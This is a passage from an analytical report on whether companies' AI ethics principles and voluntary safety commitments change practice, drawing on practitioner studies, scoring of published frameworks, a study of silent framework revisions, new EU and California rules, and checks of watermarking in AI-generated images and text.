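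In other studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, people who test for bias often work to timetables and budgets set by product teams, and have time only for a superficial check. Leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said that their colleagues avoid responsible AI because other projects offer more resources. Start-ups have the hardest time because many are struggling to survive and have no dedicated staff.

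These accounts are some evidence against the focal-point theory, which holds that a published principle gives staff a safe way to object. Ali and colleagues found that people took considerable personal risks by raising ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. If colleagues accepted the company's text as common ground, quoting it should be fairly safe. But the researchers didn't compare companies with specific rules to companies with vague ones, and interviewees are unlikely to remember disputes that a clear rule settled quickly.

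The accounts are also one-sided. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in organisational barriers, and only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. A product manager might say that some of the rejected advice was wrong or came too late to use.

### Asking about particular principles

Most of these studies cover ethics in general, but *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews about a specific text, the Australian government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles. The researchers interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at their own employer, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each participant received a summary of the principles beforehand, chose the three or four that mattered most in their work, and explained how they had dealt with them.

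Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy in 17. Fairness came up in only 10, contestability (whether people can challenge a system's output) in 8, and human-centred values in 3. Engineers have to address the most common topics anyway if they want a system to work and partners to share data. One participant said of a partner's worries about privacy, "If I don't get that trust, they're not collaborating". The low counts don't necessarily show neglect, since some of the systems made no decisions about people.

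Participants described real development decisions. One team had chosen a slightly less accurate model because its predictions were easier to explain. The transparency principle may have influenced that choice, but everyone had read the principles shortly before the interview and would naturally describe past choices in those terms. Another participant described genetic research in which each machine processes only part of a person's genome. This helps to protect privacy, but the participant said researchers do it "Not because it's safer, but because it's more efficient". Anyone who inspected the design without asking about it might have credited the privacy principle.

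Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 practitioners and "lawmakers", a group that included practising lawyers, in 20 countries. Respondents rated how badly seven obstacles affected each of six principles. Khan and colleagues concluded that "conflict in practice" was the most severe obstacle overall, but the obstacle they highlight varies by principle:

| Principle | Obstacle highlighted | Rated major or catastrophic by |
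|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Conflict in practice | 79% |
| Explainability | Conflict in practice | 79% |
| Privacy | Conflict in practice | 74% |
| Accountability | Extra constraints | 82% |
| Fairness | Extra constraints | 82% |
| Transparency | Differing interpretations | 77% |

"Extra constraints" covers office politics, missing information and management interference, so the high ratings for accountability and fairness agree with what ethics staff say in interviews. "Conflict in practice" is harder to interpret because Khan and colleagues describe it in one place as disagreement between people and in another as principles that work against each other. A respondent could have been thinking of a quarrel with a manager or a trade-off such as that between data masking and accuracy. The survey supports the view that practitioners find conflicts serious, but it can't show how many come from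 the principles.

### What practitioners credit for changes

Practitioners often explain what made a company take responsible AI more seriously. The last row of this table comes from the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, and the rest come from the review by Deng and colleagues.

| Credited cause | What practitioners report |
|---|---|
| Company policies | Some US and UK staff realised that the subject mattered when their employer introduced a policy on it |
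| Voluntary government principles | Australia's principles made practitioners more aware of issues such as fairness and accountability |
| Law, in force or expected | Managers agreed to invest in the work; many European staff first learned about privacy from EU data protection law |
| Customers | Work on explaining models gained support once customers asked for it |
| Scandal | Some early fairness work aimed mainly to respond to public disasters or avoid them |
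| Product quality | Ethics staff made progress by presenting their work as quality assurance |

Practitioners say that principles and policies mainly make them aware of a subject. When they explain why a company spent money or changed a product, they more often mention law, customers or quality. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these arguments left out ethical concerns unrelated to compliance or product quality, and they call what remains "minimum viable ethics". Responsible Care had a similar pattern, doing better on accidents than on pollution.

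The reason someone gives for a change may not be its cause. An ethics specialist who mentions a coming law in a meeting has picked the argument most likely to work, and may have raised the problem for a different reason. The specialist may have the job only because the company published principles and needed somebody to apply them, and the company may have published the principles because it expected a law. Deng and colleagues report that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write policies and create jobs before anyone can enforce a rule, much as the pre-emption theory predicts. An employee who credits the policy and a colleague who credits the law may therefore be describing the same chain of events.

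Some practitioners would prefer binding rules. For the doctoral thesis *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), Malone-Gawu interviewed nine practitioners, who said that voluntary ethics varied between teams and weakened under deadlines. Several wanted common standards like those in the EU's AI Act. In the policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali and her co-authors argue that regulation could give leaders a reason to prioritise ethics and could protect employees who raise problems. Nine interviews can't show how widely practitioners share this preference, and ethics staff have an interest in rules that would strengthen their position.

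### Energy use

Researchers have seldom asked about sustainability, the last of Salesforce's five principles. Deng and colleagues don't list energy use among the main topics of their search, although their list runs from fairness to accessibility. The Australian principles include "human, social and environmental wellbeing", which came up in 11 of the 21 CSIRO interviews. But the environmental remarks that Sanderson and colleagues report under that heading are about a project's purpose, such as helping a threatened species, or a client's priorities, and none are about the electricity that the AI uses.

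In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 45 of 52 practitioners endorsed sustainability, placing it second of 21 principles. But support was high for every principle, with four getting 44 endorsements and even the least popular getting 38. Respondents could agree that a principle matters without having to choose between saving energy and a more accurate model.

These figures may also contain an error. The rankings cover 81 people, 77 of whom endorsed transparency, the most popular principle. The percentage given for all 99 respondents works out to 77 people as well, so either none of the other 18 endorsed transparency or one of the numbers is wrong.

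Seven participants in the interview study *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) worried about data centres' energy use, and two of them wanted fines or regulation. An engineer can worry about this without ever measuring the energy use of their own model.

*How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025) interviewed companies about their efforts and about regulation. *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2025) asked practitioners which tools they used and whether they considered sustainability when evaluating a system. These questions are useful because a team that doesn't measure energy can't tell whether its model is "right-sized". However, the second study only accepted participants who showed an interest in sustainability, so it can show what such engineers do but not how common those practices are.

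### Who takes part

Volunteer bias can greatly distort a survey result even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, and 200 of them care about energy use. Half of those 200 measure it, and so do 5 per cent of the other 800, which makes 140 engineers, or 14 per cent. If 30 per cent of the engineers who care answer a survey, but only 5 per cent of the rest do, the researchers get 60 replies from the first group and 40 from the second. Of these 100 respondents, 32 measure energy use, which is more than double the true share.

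Many of the published samples are open to this problem. Khan and colleagues recruited through contacts and social media. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, recruited in much the same way for seven interviews and a survey of 51 people. They concluded that companies do too little to apply ethical guidelines in everyday engineering. But about half of their survey respondents worked in software development, and only 28 per cent in both software and AI, so many were probably judging AI work they were not closely involved in. Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, in *Brokering Ethics*, interviewed 22 users of the Data Ethics Canvas, a voluntary framework from a non-profit organisation. Interviewing users is a sensible way to learn how people use the framework, but it leaves out those who looked at it and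 did not use it.

Non-disclosure agreements make it harder to recruit interviewees. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited such agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. It's unclear which way the missing interviews bias the results. The people who declined may have seen the worst cases, or those who agreed may have had more to complain about.

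Self-reporting also introduces errors, because people forget decisions, tidy up their reasons and protect their employers. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 77 per cent said that their organisation considers ethics in its AI processes or develops policies for AI projects, but a respondent whose organisation discusses ethics at one meeting a year might reasonably have said yes. Observation can give a less flattering picture, as it did when Nahar and colleagues found the ignored templates.

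Participants are also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues found only nine papers with participants from Asia. Their figure for the share of papers with US participants is unreliable, because they give it as about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another. Attitudes seem to differ between countries. In one comparison they cite, US technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers expected it to narrow income gaps between regions. A principle about bias may therefore prompt more debate in a US office than in a Chinese one.

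There is also little research on generative AI. Most of the 161 papers deal with older systems that classify or predict, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. Pressure to launch may be stronger at these companies, but employees may also have more power to object because their skills are scarce.

### The case against the "gap"

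Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people work out what a principle means while they are building something, and that their profession and employer influence which problems they recognise as ethical. They reject the idea, found in much of this literature, of a gap between principle and practice, because it implies that a company starts with a settled principle that its staff then carry out or fail to carry out.

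The evidence comes from 14 interviews between October 2025 and February 2026 with people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. People in this field broadly share a commitment to ending exploitation, yet they still disagree about what responsible design requires. That disagreement is harder to attribute to commercial pressure than bad practice at an ordinary technology company would be.

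A system might, for example, look for signs of trafficking in escort advertisements, but some of those signs also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing which signs to use affects who comes under suspicion, even though it looks like a technical decision about data. A police investigator and a support worker could both sincerely say they were putting safety first, though the investigator may worry most about missing a victim and the support worker about exposing someone to the police.

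Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow a concern through four stages. Someone has to notice it, judge it important, act on it, and get it built into the system or the rules around it. These stages can overlap and repeat, and a concern can disappear at any of them.

This account explains some of the evidence better than the idea of a gap does. The data scientists who told Nahar and colleagues that their projects raised no concerns hadn't noticed that a principle applied to them, so they weren't knowingly breaking it. At CSIRO, participants took fairness to mean diverse training data, non-discrimination, or a fair division of costs and benefits. A researcher who judged all their work by one of these definitions would find failures that the engineers might reasonably dispute.

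The account fits the company interviews less well. Many of the ethics staff had noticed a problem, judged it important and recommended a change that the product team didn't make. "Gap" seems a fair word for this. Do-Ngoc and Carmel accept that commercial incentives can plausibly explain such cases, and say that some concerns are "deferred or left unrealised". Fourteen interviews in an unusual field can't show which pattern is more common elsewhere.

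Whether practice can fall short of a principle also depends on how specific the principle is. An unlabelled message from an AI agent falls short of a promise that agents will identify themselves, whatever the designer's profession. But practice can't clearly fall short of "the appropriate balance" between automation and human judgement until somebody decides what that balance is for a particular product.

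The disagreement affects what a company should do. If staff recognise problems but lack power, the company should let its ethics reviewers delay a launch. If nobody recognises the problems, that authority will achieve little, and the company would do better to consult the people its system affects while it can still change the design. To find out which failure is more common, a company could log every ethical concern that staff raise, along with what the team decided and why. The log would not include problems that nobody noticed, so someone from outside would also have to test the finished product.

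## Scoring companies' published conduct against their promises

Few companies publish a log of the ethical concerns that their staff raise, so outsiders mostly judge them by the documents they do publish. A researcher breaks a promise into yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, and looks for evidence that the company has met each one. This method covers many companies at once and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But researchers can only credit what a company chooses to disclose, and they can rarely tell when or why it adopted a practice.

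### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Salesforce, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

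The commitments include no test of whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore took 30 phrases from the text and made each one an indicator worth one point. They collected the companies' own blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards, and used an AI search service to find more. They excluded press reports and leaks. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

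The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13 per cent). Salesforce got 15 (50 per cent).

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. In the headline figures, the average score was 17 per cent, and eleven companies, including Salesforce, scored zero. In the detailed results, the average was 23 per cent, and ten companies scored zero. The two differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, scored zero in the headline figures but full marks in the detailed results, on the grounds that it doesn't develop the most advanced models.

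Points awarded by default matter more for watermarking, where the average score was 92 per cent. Eight companies got all four points because their main models produce no sound or images to watermark. Excluding those 32 points, the companies met about 50 per cent of the remaining indicators.

Salesforce was one of the eight. Its points break down like this:

| Commitment | Salesforce's points | What decided them |
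|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 0 of 3 | 21 exercises, with too little detail about them |
| Sharing information | 2 of 4 | Membership of two groups that work on AI safety or standards |
| Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 | No relevant information |
| Reports from outsiders | 0 of 2 | A reward scheme for finding security flaws that doesn't mention AI systems |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Awarded by default |
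| Public reporting | 4 of 7 | Documents on what its models can do and are for, but no safety results |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Safety research, the Einstein Trust Layer and a child protection task force |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Support for climate non-profits and AI teaching in schools |

### How a company gets a zero or a one

The first indicator is internal red teaming, which under the commitment should cover areas including misuse, risks to society and national security. Salesforce had reported 19 internal exercises, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because they found no evidence that the exercises covered those areas. A company that tested for all three without disclosing it would get the same zero as one that tested for none of them.

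The standard may also have varied between companies. Amazon got the point for stating that its staff red-team its AI systems by hand, though the published justification for the score doesn't list the risks they looked for. At first the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments such as "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

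Salesforce got the point for protecting children because it took part in a technology industry task force against child sexual abuse material, for which Wang and colleagues cite a document from 2019. Salesforce made its promise in September 2023, so the promise can't have caused something the company was doing four years earlier. In their automated search, the researchers also asked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, several months before the first companies signed.

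The privacy point is also awkward because Salesforce earned it for the Einstein Trust Layer's data masking, which the company switched off for its AI agents in 2024, the last year the scores cover. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so Salesforce would probably have kept the point anyway.

Companies could easily raise some scores of zero. Salesforce has cited its reward scheme for finding security flaws as evidence that it kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because the company didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. If the scheme did cover them, saying so on a web page might have earned Salesforce a point without any change in its engineering practice.

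Companies can best justify silence about how they protect model weights, since a detailed description of their security could help a thief. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point. Wang and colleagues also doubt that the commitment on weights makes sense for companies that mostly use other developers' models.

All sixteen companies had signed, so the study can't compare them with non-signers. The scores suggest a selection effect. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The two-month difference is small, since both groups had over 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

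The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the rest. Membership itself earned points for sharing information with other companies, which explains part of the gap. Four of the six founded the forum in the same month that they promised the White House to "establish or join" one. They may have founded it because of the promise, or promised something they had already arranged.

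Every company got the point for describing what its models can do, which also advertises the models, but none got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

### How companies respond to being scored

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about building their models, what the models can do and how people use them. For the first edition, in October 2023, its researchers scored ten companies on 100 indicators using public information, and let the companies contest the results. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to report on themselves, and 14 did.

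*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition found, credits the second edition with a direct effect on companies. To take part, companies set up internal processes for producing standard reports, which included information they had never disclosed before. This is fairly good evidence that outside scoring can change what a company does, although it comes from the people who run the index. However, the change was in disclosure. A company can gain points by reporting things it was already doing, so its score can rise without any change to its models.

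The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety policies, summarises the index's three editions as an initial improvement followed by a decline. If companies disclose more mainly because someone is asking, they may disclose less when the novelty wears off or the questions get harder.

### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

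Some promises, such as publishing a safety framework, need no interpretation. Sixteen companies made this promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A safety framework explains how a developer tests its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more companies had signed by February 2025. Salesforce is not among the twenty.

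Twelve of the twenty have published a framework. The research organisation METR listed them in December 2025, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Zhu's study of September 2026 covers the same twelve. The publication dates that Zhu collected make it possible to say more about cause than usual:

| First framework published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the company signed | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic |
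| June 2024 | Naver |
| 3 to 17 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere, Nvidia |
| None | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The four companies in the first row published before they signed, so signing can't have been the reason. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, only four days before the UK government announced the commitments, and may have known they were coming. Magic, a small developer of coding models, published in July 2024 and signed the following February.

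The other sixteen companies signed without having a framework, and eight of them then published one. Seven of the eight did so in the same two weeks, around the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025. The promise, combined with a public event where a missing framework would be noticed, very probably changed what these companies published. It is hard to explain otherwise why companies on two continents would issue the same kind of document at the same time.

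Two of the eight companies without a framework published other documents. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing AI governance without covering severe risks, and Samsung issued a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

A company can publish a framework and still get poor marks for safety. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. xAI had published a framework, Mistral had promised one, and DeepSeek had done neither.

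### How much the frameworks promise

A company can keep the Seoul promise by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

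A framework could score from 0 per cent, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent on each criterion. Definite language such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent.

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and note that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing text on every criterion, and got 54 per cent. This figure is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each of 65 criteria favours any that were too high by mistake. Even so, companies could promise much more by adopting text that others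 have already published.

The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing text would score 75 per cent and the median framework scored 20. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. The frameworks largely leave out the authority that ethics staff say they lack.

Companies look better under a simpler count of which commitments their frameworks include. METR's December 2025 review found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development. Stelling and colleagues agree that such clauses exist, but point out that many use phrases like "as appropriate" and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. A yes-or-no count scores these clauses the same as firm rules.

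Rankings also change with the criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave them 5 and 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and that Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24 per cent. They disclose this connection and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check the scores themselves.

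Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a careful company with a brief framework would score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. They cite xAI as an example of a company whose promise had little effect on its conduct. Its framework promised to share the results of its safety tests, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card.

### What companies change when they revise

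Companies can also weaken a framework after researchers have scored it. Salesforce rewrote its guidelines without telling readers, and Zhu measured how often developers make similar changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version that could be found, along with anything each company had published about the changes, such as a changelog or blog post.

Zhu follows each commitment, such as a promise to test a model every six months, from one version to the next and records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. A change counts as material, rather than as rewording, if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result.

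Zhu treats a present-tense statement of practice as equal in strength to "must". By that rule, Salesforce's change from "We must also be transparent" to "while also being transparent" would probably not count as material, even though it removed the word "must", which employees could have quoted.

Across twelve revisions by seven companies, 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. This excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which came from a single revision by Meta. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 48 per cent. Neither figure is obviously right, since a company can add ten minor promises while removing one that would have stopped a launch. Zhu's rules also count a change as a weakening if it both strengthens and weakens a commitment. Without those cases, the 75 per cent figure falls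 to 70.

The study then asks whether someone who read only the company's own account would know that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. These three changes, all of them weakenings, got different answers:

| Company | Earlier text | Later text | Company's account | Zhu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | States the change | Announced |
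| Google DeepMind | A threshold at which AI progress speeds up "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | The same threshold, "from historical rates" | Says it "sharpened" its definitions | Partly announced |
| OpenAI | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside testing at the company's discretion | Twelve listed changes, none about this | Silent |

Zhu combines the verdicts in a silent revision rate. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number that the company's account doesn't identify at all, then

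strict rate = (S + P) / M  
lenient rate = S / M

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partly announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate is (118 + 134) / 392, or 64 per cent, and the lenient rate is 118 / 392, or 30 per cent. For the partly announced changes, about a third of the total, a reader would learn roughly which part of the framework had changed but would have to compare the two versions to find out how.

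The other four revisions were by xAI, which published no account of any of them. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent. Zhu also left out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. The one redlined revision that the study examined had only five material changes, so including the five omitted revisions would probably have lowered the rate only slightly. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate more, to 49 per cent.

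Long explanations didn't necessarily cover most of the changes. Anthropic's largest revision dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. The company's account of the revision ran to over 14,000 words and explained that decision at length, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still unannounced or only partly announced. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

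Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu's published counts show where the difference comes from:

| | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) | 57 (38%) |
| Partly announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) | 53 (35%) |
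| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) | 41 (27%) |
| Total | 187 | 54 | 151 |

Companies left out 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings entirely. The larger difference was in how often they mentioned a change without making its direction clear, as Google DeepMind did with "sharpened". The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, although some contained only two or four strengthenings. Zhu thinks it fits decoupling but doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may be keener to describe what they have added.

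The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who designed the rules and settled the disputed cases. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models also did the checks. Their agreement shows that the rules can be applied consistently, but the models could all be making the same mistake.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes and closely matched Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Nearly all of the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced", and the difference between weakenings and strengthenings lies in that same distinction.

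The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent over the same checks. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them looks the most secure. It doesn't depend on how anyone reads a changelog, and the share of weakenings stays between 67 and 78 per cent when any one company is left out.

The weakenings are less clear as evidence about engineering. A company would have little reason to weaken a framework that everyone inside it ignored. Meta's decision to replace "Do not release" suggests that somebody expected the old rule to constrain releases, or at least to embarrass the company if it ignored the rule. But a rule won't stop many launches if the company rewrites it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Companies may also have learned that some early commitments were badly designed. Telling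 these explanations apart would require records of the decisions.

### When promises become legal duties

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026) reported that most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary. By then, the European Union and California had begun to attach legal consequences to safety frameworks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Developers that don't sign must show this another way. Signatories must write a safety framework and review it at least once a year. When they update it, they have five business days to send the new version to the EU's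 AI Office, with a changelog of how and why it changed.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it's unclear what would count as a violation.

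Companies that ignored Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, faced almost no penalty, so the fine in California's law is a real difference. But the law largely lets developers decide what to promise, so a company can reduce its legal risk either by improving its conduct or by promising less.

Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework appears to have replaced a voluntary promise with a weaker legal minimum. The earlier version promised an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve the document. The new one promises this at least every twelve months, which matches the minimum in the EU code. Microsoft's changelog describes the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

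Zhu compared revisions from before and after the California law took effect:

| | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a published account | 3 | 5 |
| Changes silent or partly announced | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Weakenings among changes to existing commitments, xAI included | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |

These figures don't show that the law made companies less open, and Zhu doesn't conclude that it did. There are only eight revisions, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the second period. Of the two companies that appear in both, Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48. Companies also knew about the law before it took effect, since California's governor signed it in September 2025, and the EU code had come out that July.

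A simpler reason not to expect much change is that the law requires companies to justify a revision, which they can do without listing what they revised. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, or to publish a redline. The EU's AI Office could act without such a rule, because it already receives each new version from the companies that have signed the code. It can compare the versions itself and ask about any commitment that has disappeared.

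## Checking released models and products

A regulator who compares two versions of a safety framework sees only what the company chose to write, but researchers can also inspect the products. They can generate an image and examine the file, or check a model's download page for an energy figure. They can do most of these checks without the company's cooperation, and they sometimes find practices it never announced.

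An inspection on a single date measures practice at that time. Most inspections published so far lack a comparison with other companies or an earlier date, which would help show what effect a principle had.

### Marks on AI-made images

Salesforce's honesty guideline mentions watermarks as a way to disclose that an AI made something. An image can carry a visible label for people or a hidden mark for software. The hidden mark may be metadata (text stored in the image file), an invisible watermark (tiny pixel changes that a matching detector can find) or a fingerprint (a code computed from the image and kept in a database). Metadata is the easiest to remove, and social media platforms often strip it.

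*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) checked 50 widely used image generators. Ten came from companies that had trained their own model, 30 were apps and websites from the top search results, and ten ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers asked each for at least two images, one of a PhD student and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation and any public code, examined the metadata, and ran the available detectors. One detector reads C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of where a file came from.

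A system got full credit for a hidden mark if the researchers detected one or if the provider's documentation said it used one, so a provider's statement alone was enough. It got partial credit if only some of its images had a watermark. For visible labels, a system got full credit if it always added one to the deepfake, and partial credit if the label was optional or users could pay to remove it.

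| Kind of system | Checked | Hidden mark: full, partial | Visible label: full, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Another company's model, through its interface | 15 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Own brand, underlying model not named | 15 | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| All | 50 | 14, 5 | 4, 5 |

The headline figure of 38 per cent for hidden marks counts all 19 systems with full or partial credit. For visible labels, the paper's abstract gives 8 per cent and its results section gives 18 per cent, apparently because the abstract counts only the four systems with full credit. Counting only full credit for both measures gives 28 per cent for hidden marks and 8 per cent for labels. Systems could get full credit for hidden marks that were easy to remove, and six of the 19 relied on ordinary metadata alone.

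It is hard to tell from a mark on an image why it is there. Six of the eight invisible watermarks matched a free software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use in their popular image models. The app makers did not mention these watermarks, and some may not know that their images have them. Several small companies put a visible label on images and sell a paid plan that removes it. Counting all of these marks as honesty would overstate the principle's effect, because some come from a software default and others help sell paid plans.

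Rijsbosch and colleagues' results allow a small comparison, which they did not make themselves, between companies that had promised to mark images and companies that hadn't. Four of the ten companies with their own models (Adobe, Google, OpenAI and Stability AI) had signed the White House commitments, which cover watermarking. All four marked their images, but so did four of the other six. If signing made no difference, a split this favourable to the signers would still occur by chance one time in three.

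*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure in an experiment from September 2026. Of 17 images and videos generated with ten popular tools, 15 (88 per cent) contained a machine-readable sign that an AI had made them. This does not show a rise from 38 per cent, because the later study left out the small apps that had done worst. Five tools appear in both studies: ChatGPT, Gemini, Firefly, Runway and xAI's Grok. All five already marked their images in 2025, so the studies show no change among them.

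The team then posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Within 24 hours the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent), and they had stripped most of the original signals from the files. So even if an AI developer marks every image it produces, viewers may not see a label. In a separate sample of posts found by searching for words such as "war" and "trump", 14 of 43 deepfakes had a label from the platform or the person who posted them.

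### Watermarks in text

Anyone can read an image's metadata, but checking text for a watermark requires a secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method the company chose for new Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Often several next words would work equally well, and a model normally picks one using a random number. A watermarked model instead uses numbers calculated from the key and the preceding words.

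In SynthID-Text, the model draws several candidate words, scores each one using a key, and favours the higher scores. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ordinary text averages 0.5, while text that always uses the higher-scoring of two different candidates averages about 0.67. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores and, over a long passage, tell the two apart. When only one word fits, both candidates are the same and the average stays at 0.5, so the watermark is weak in computer code and short factual answers.

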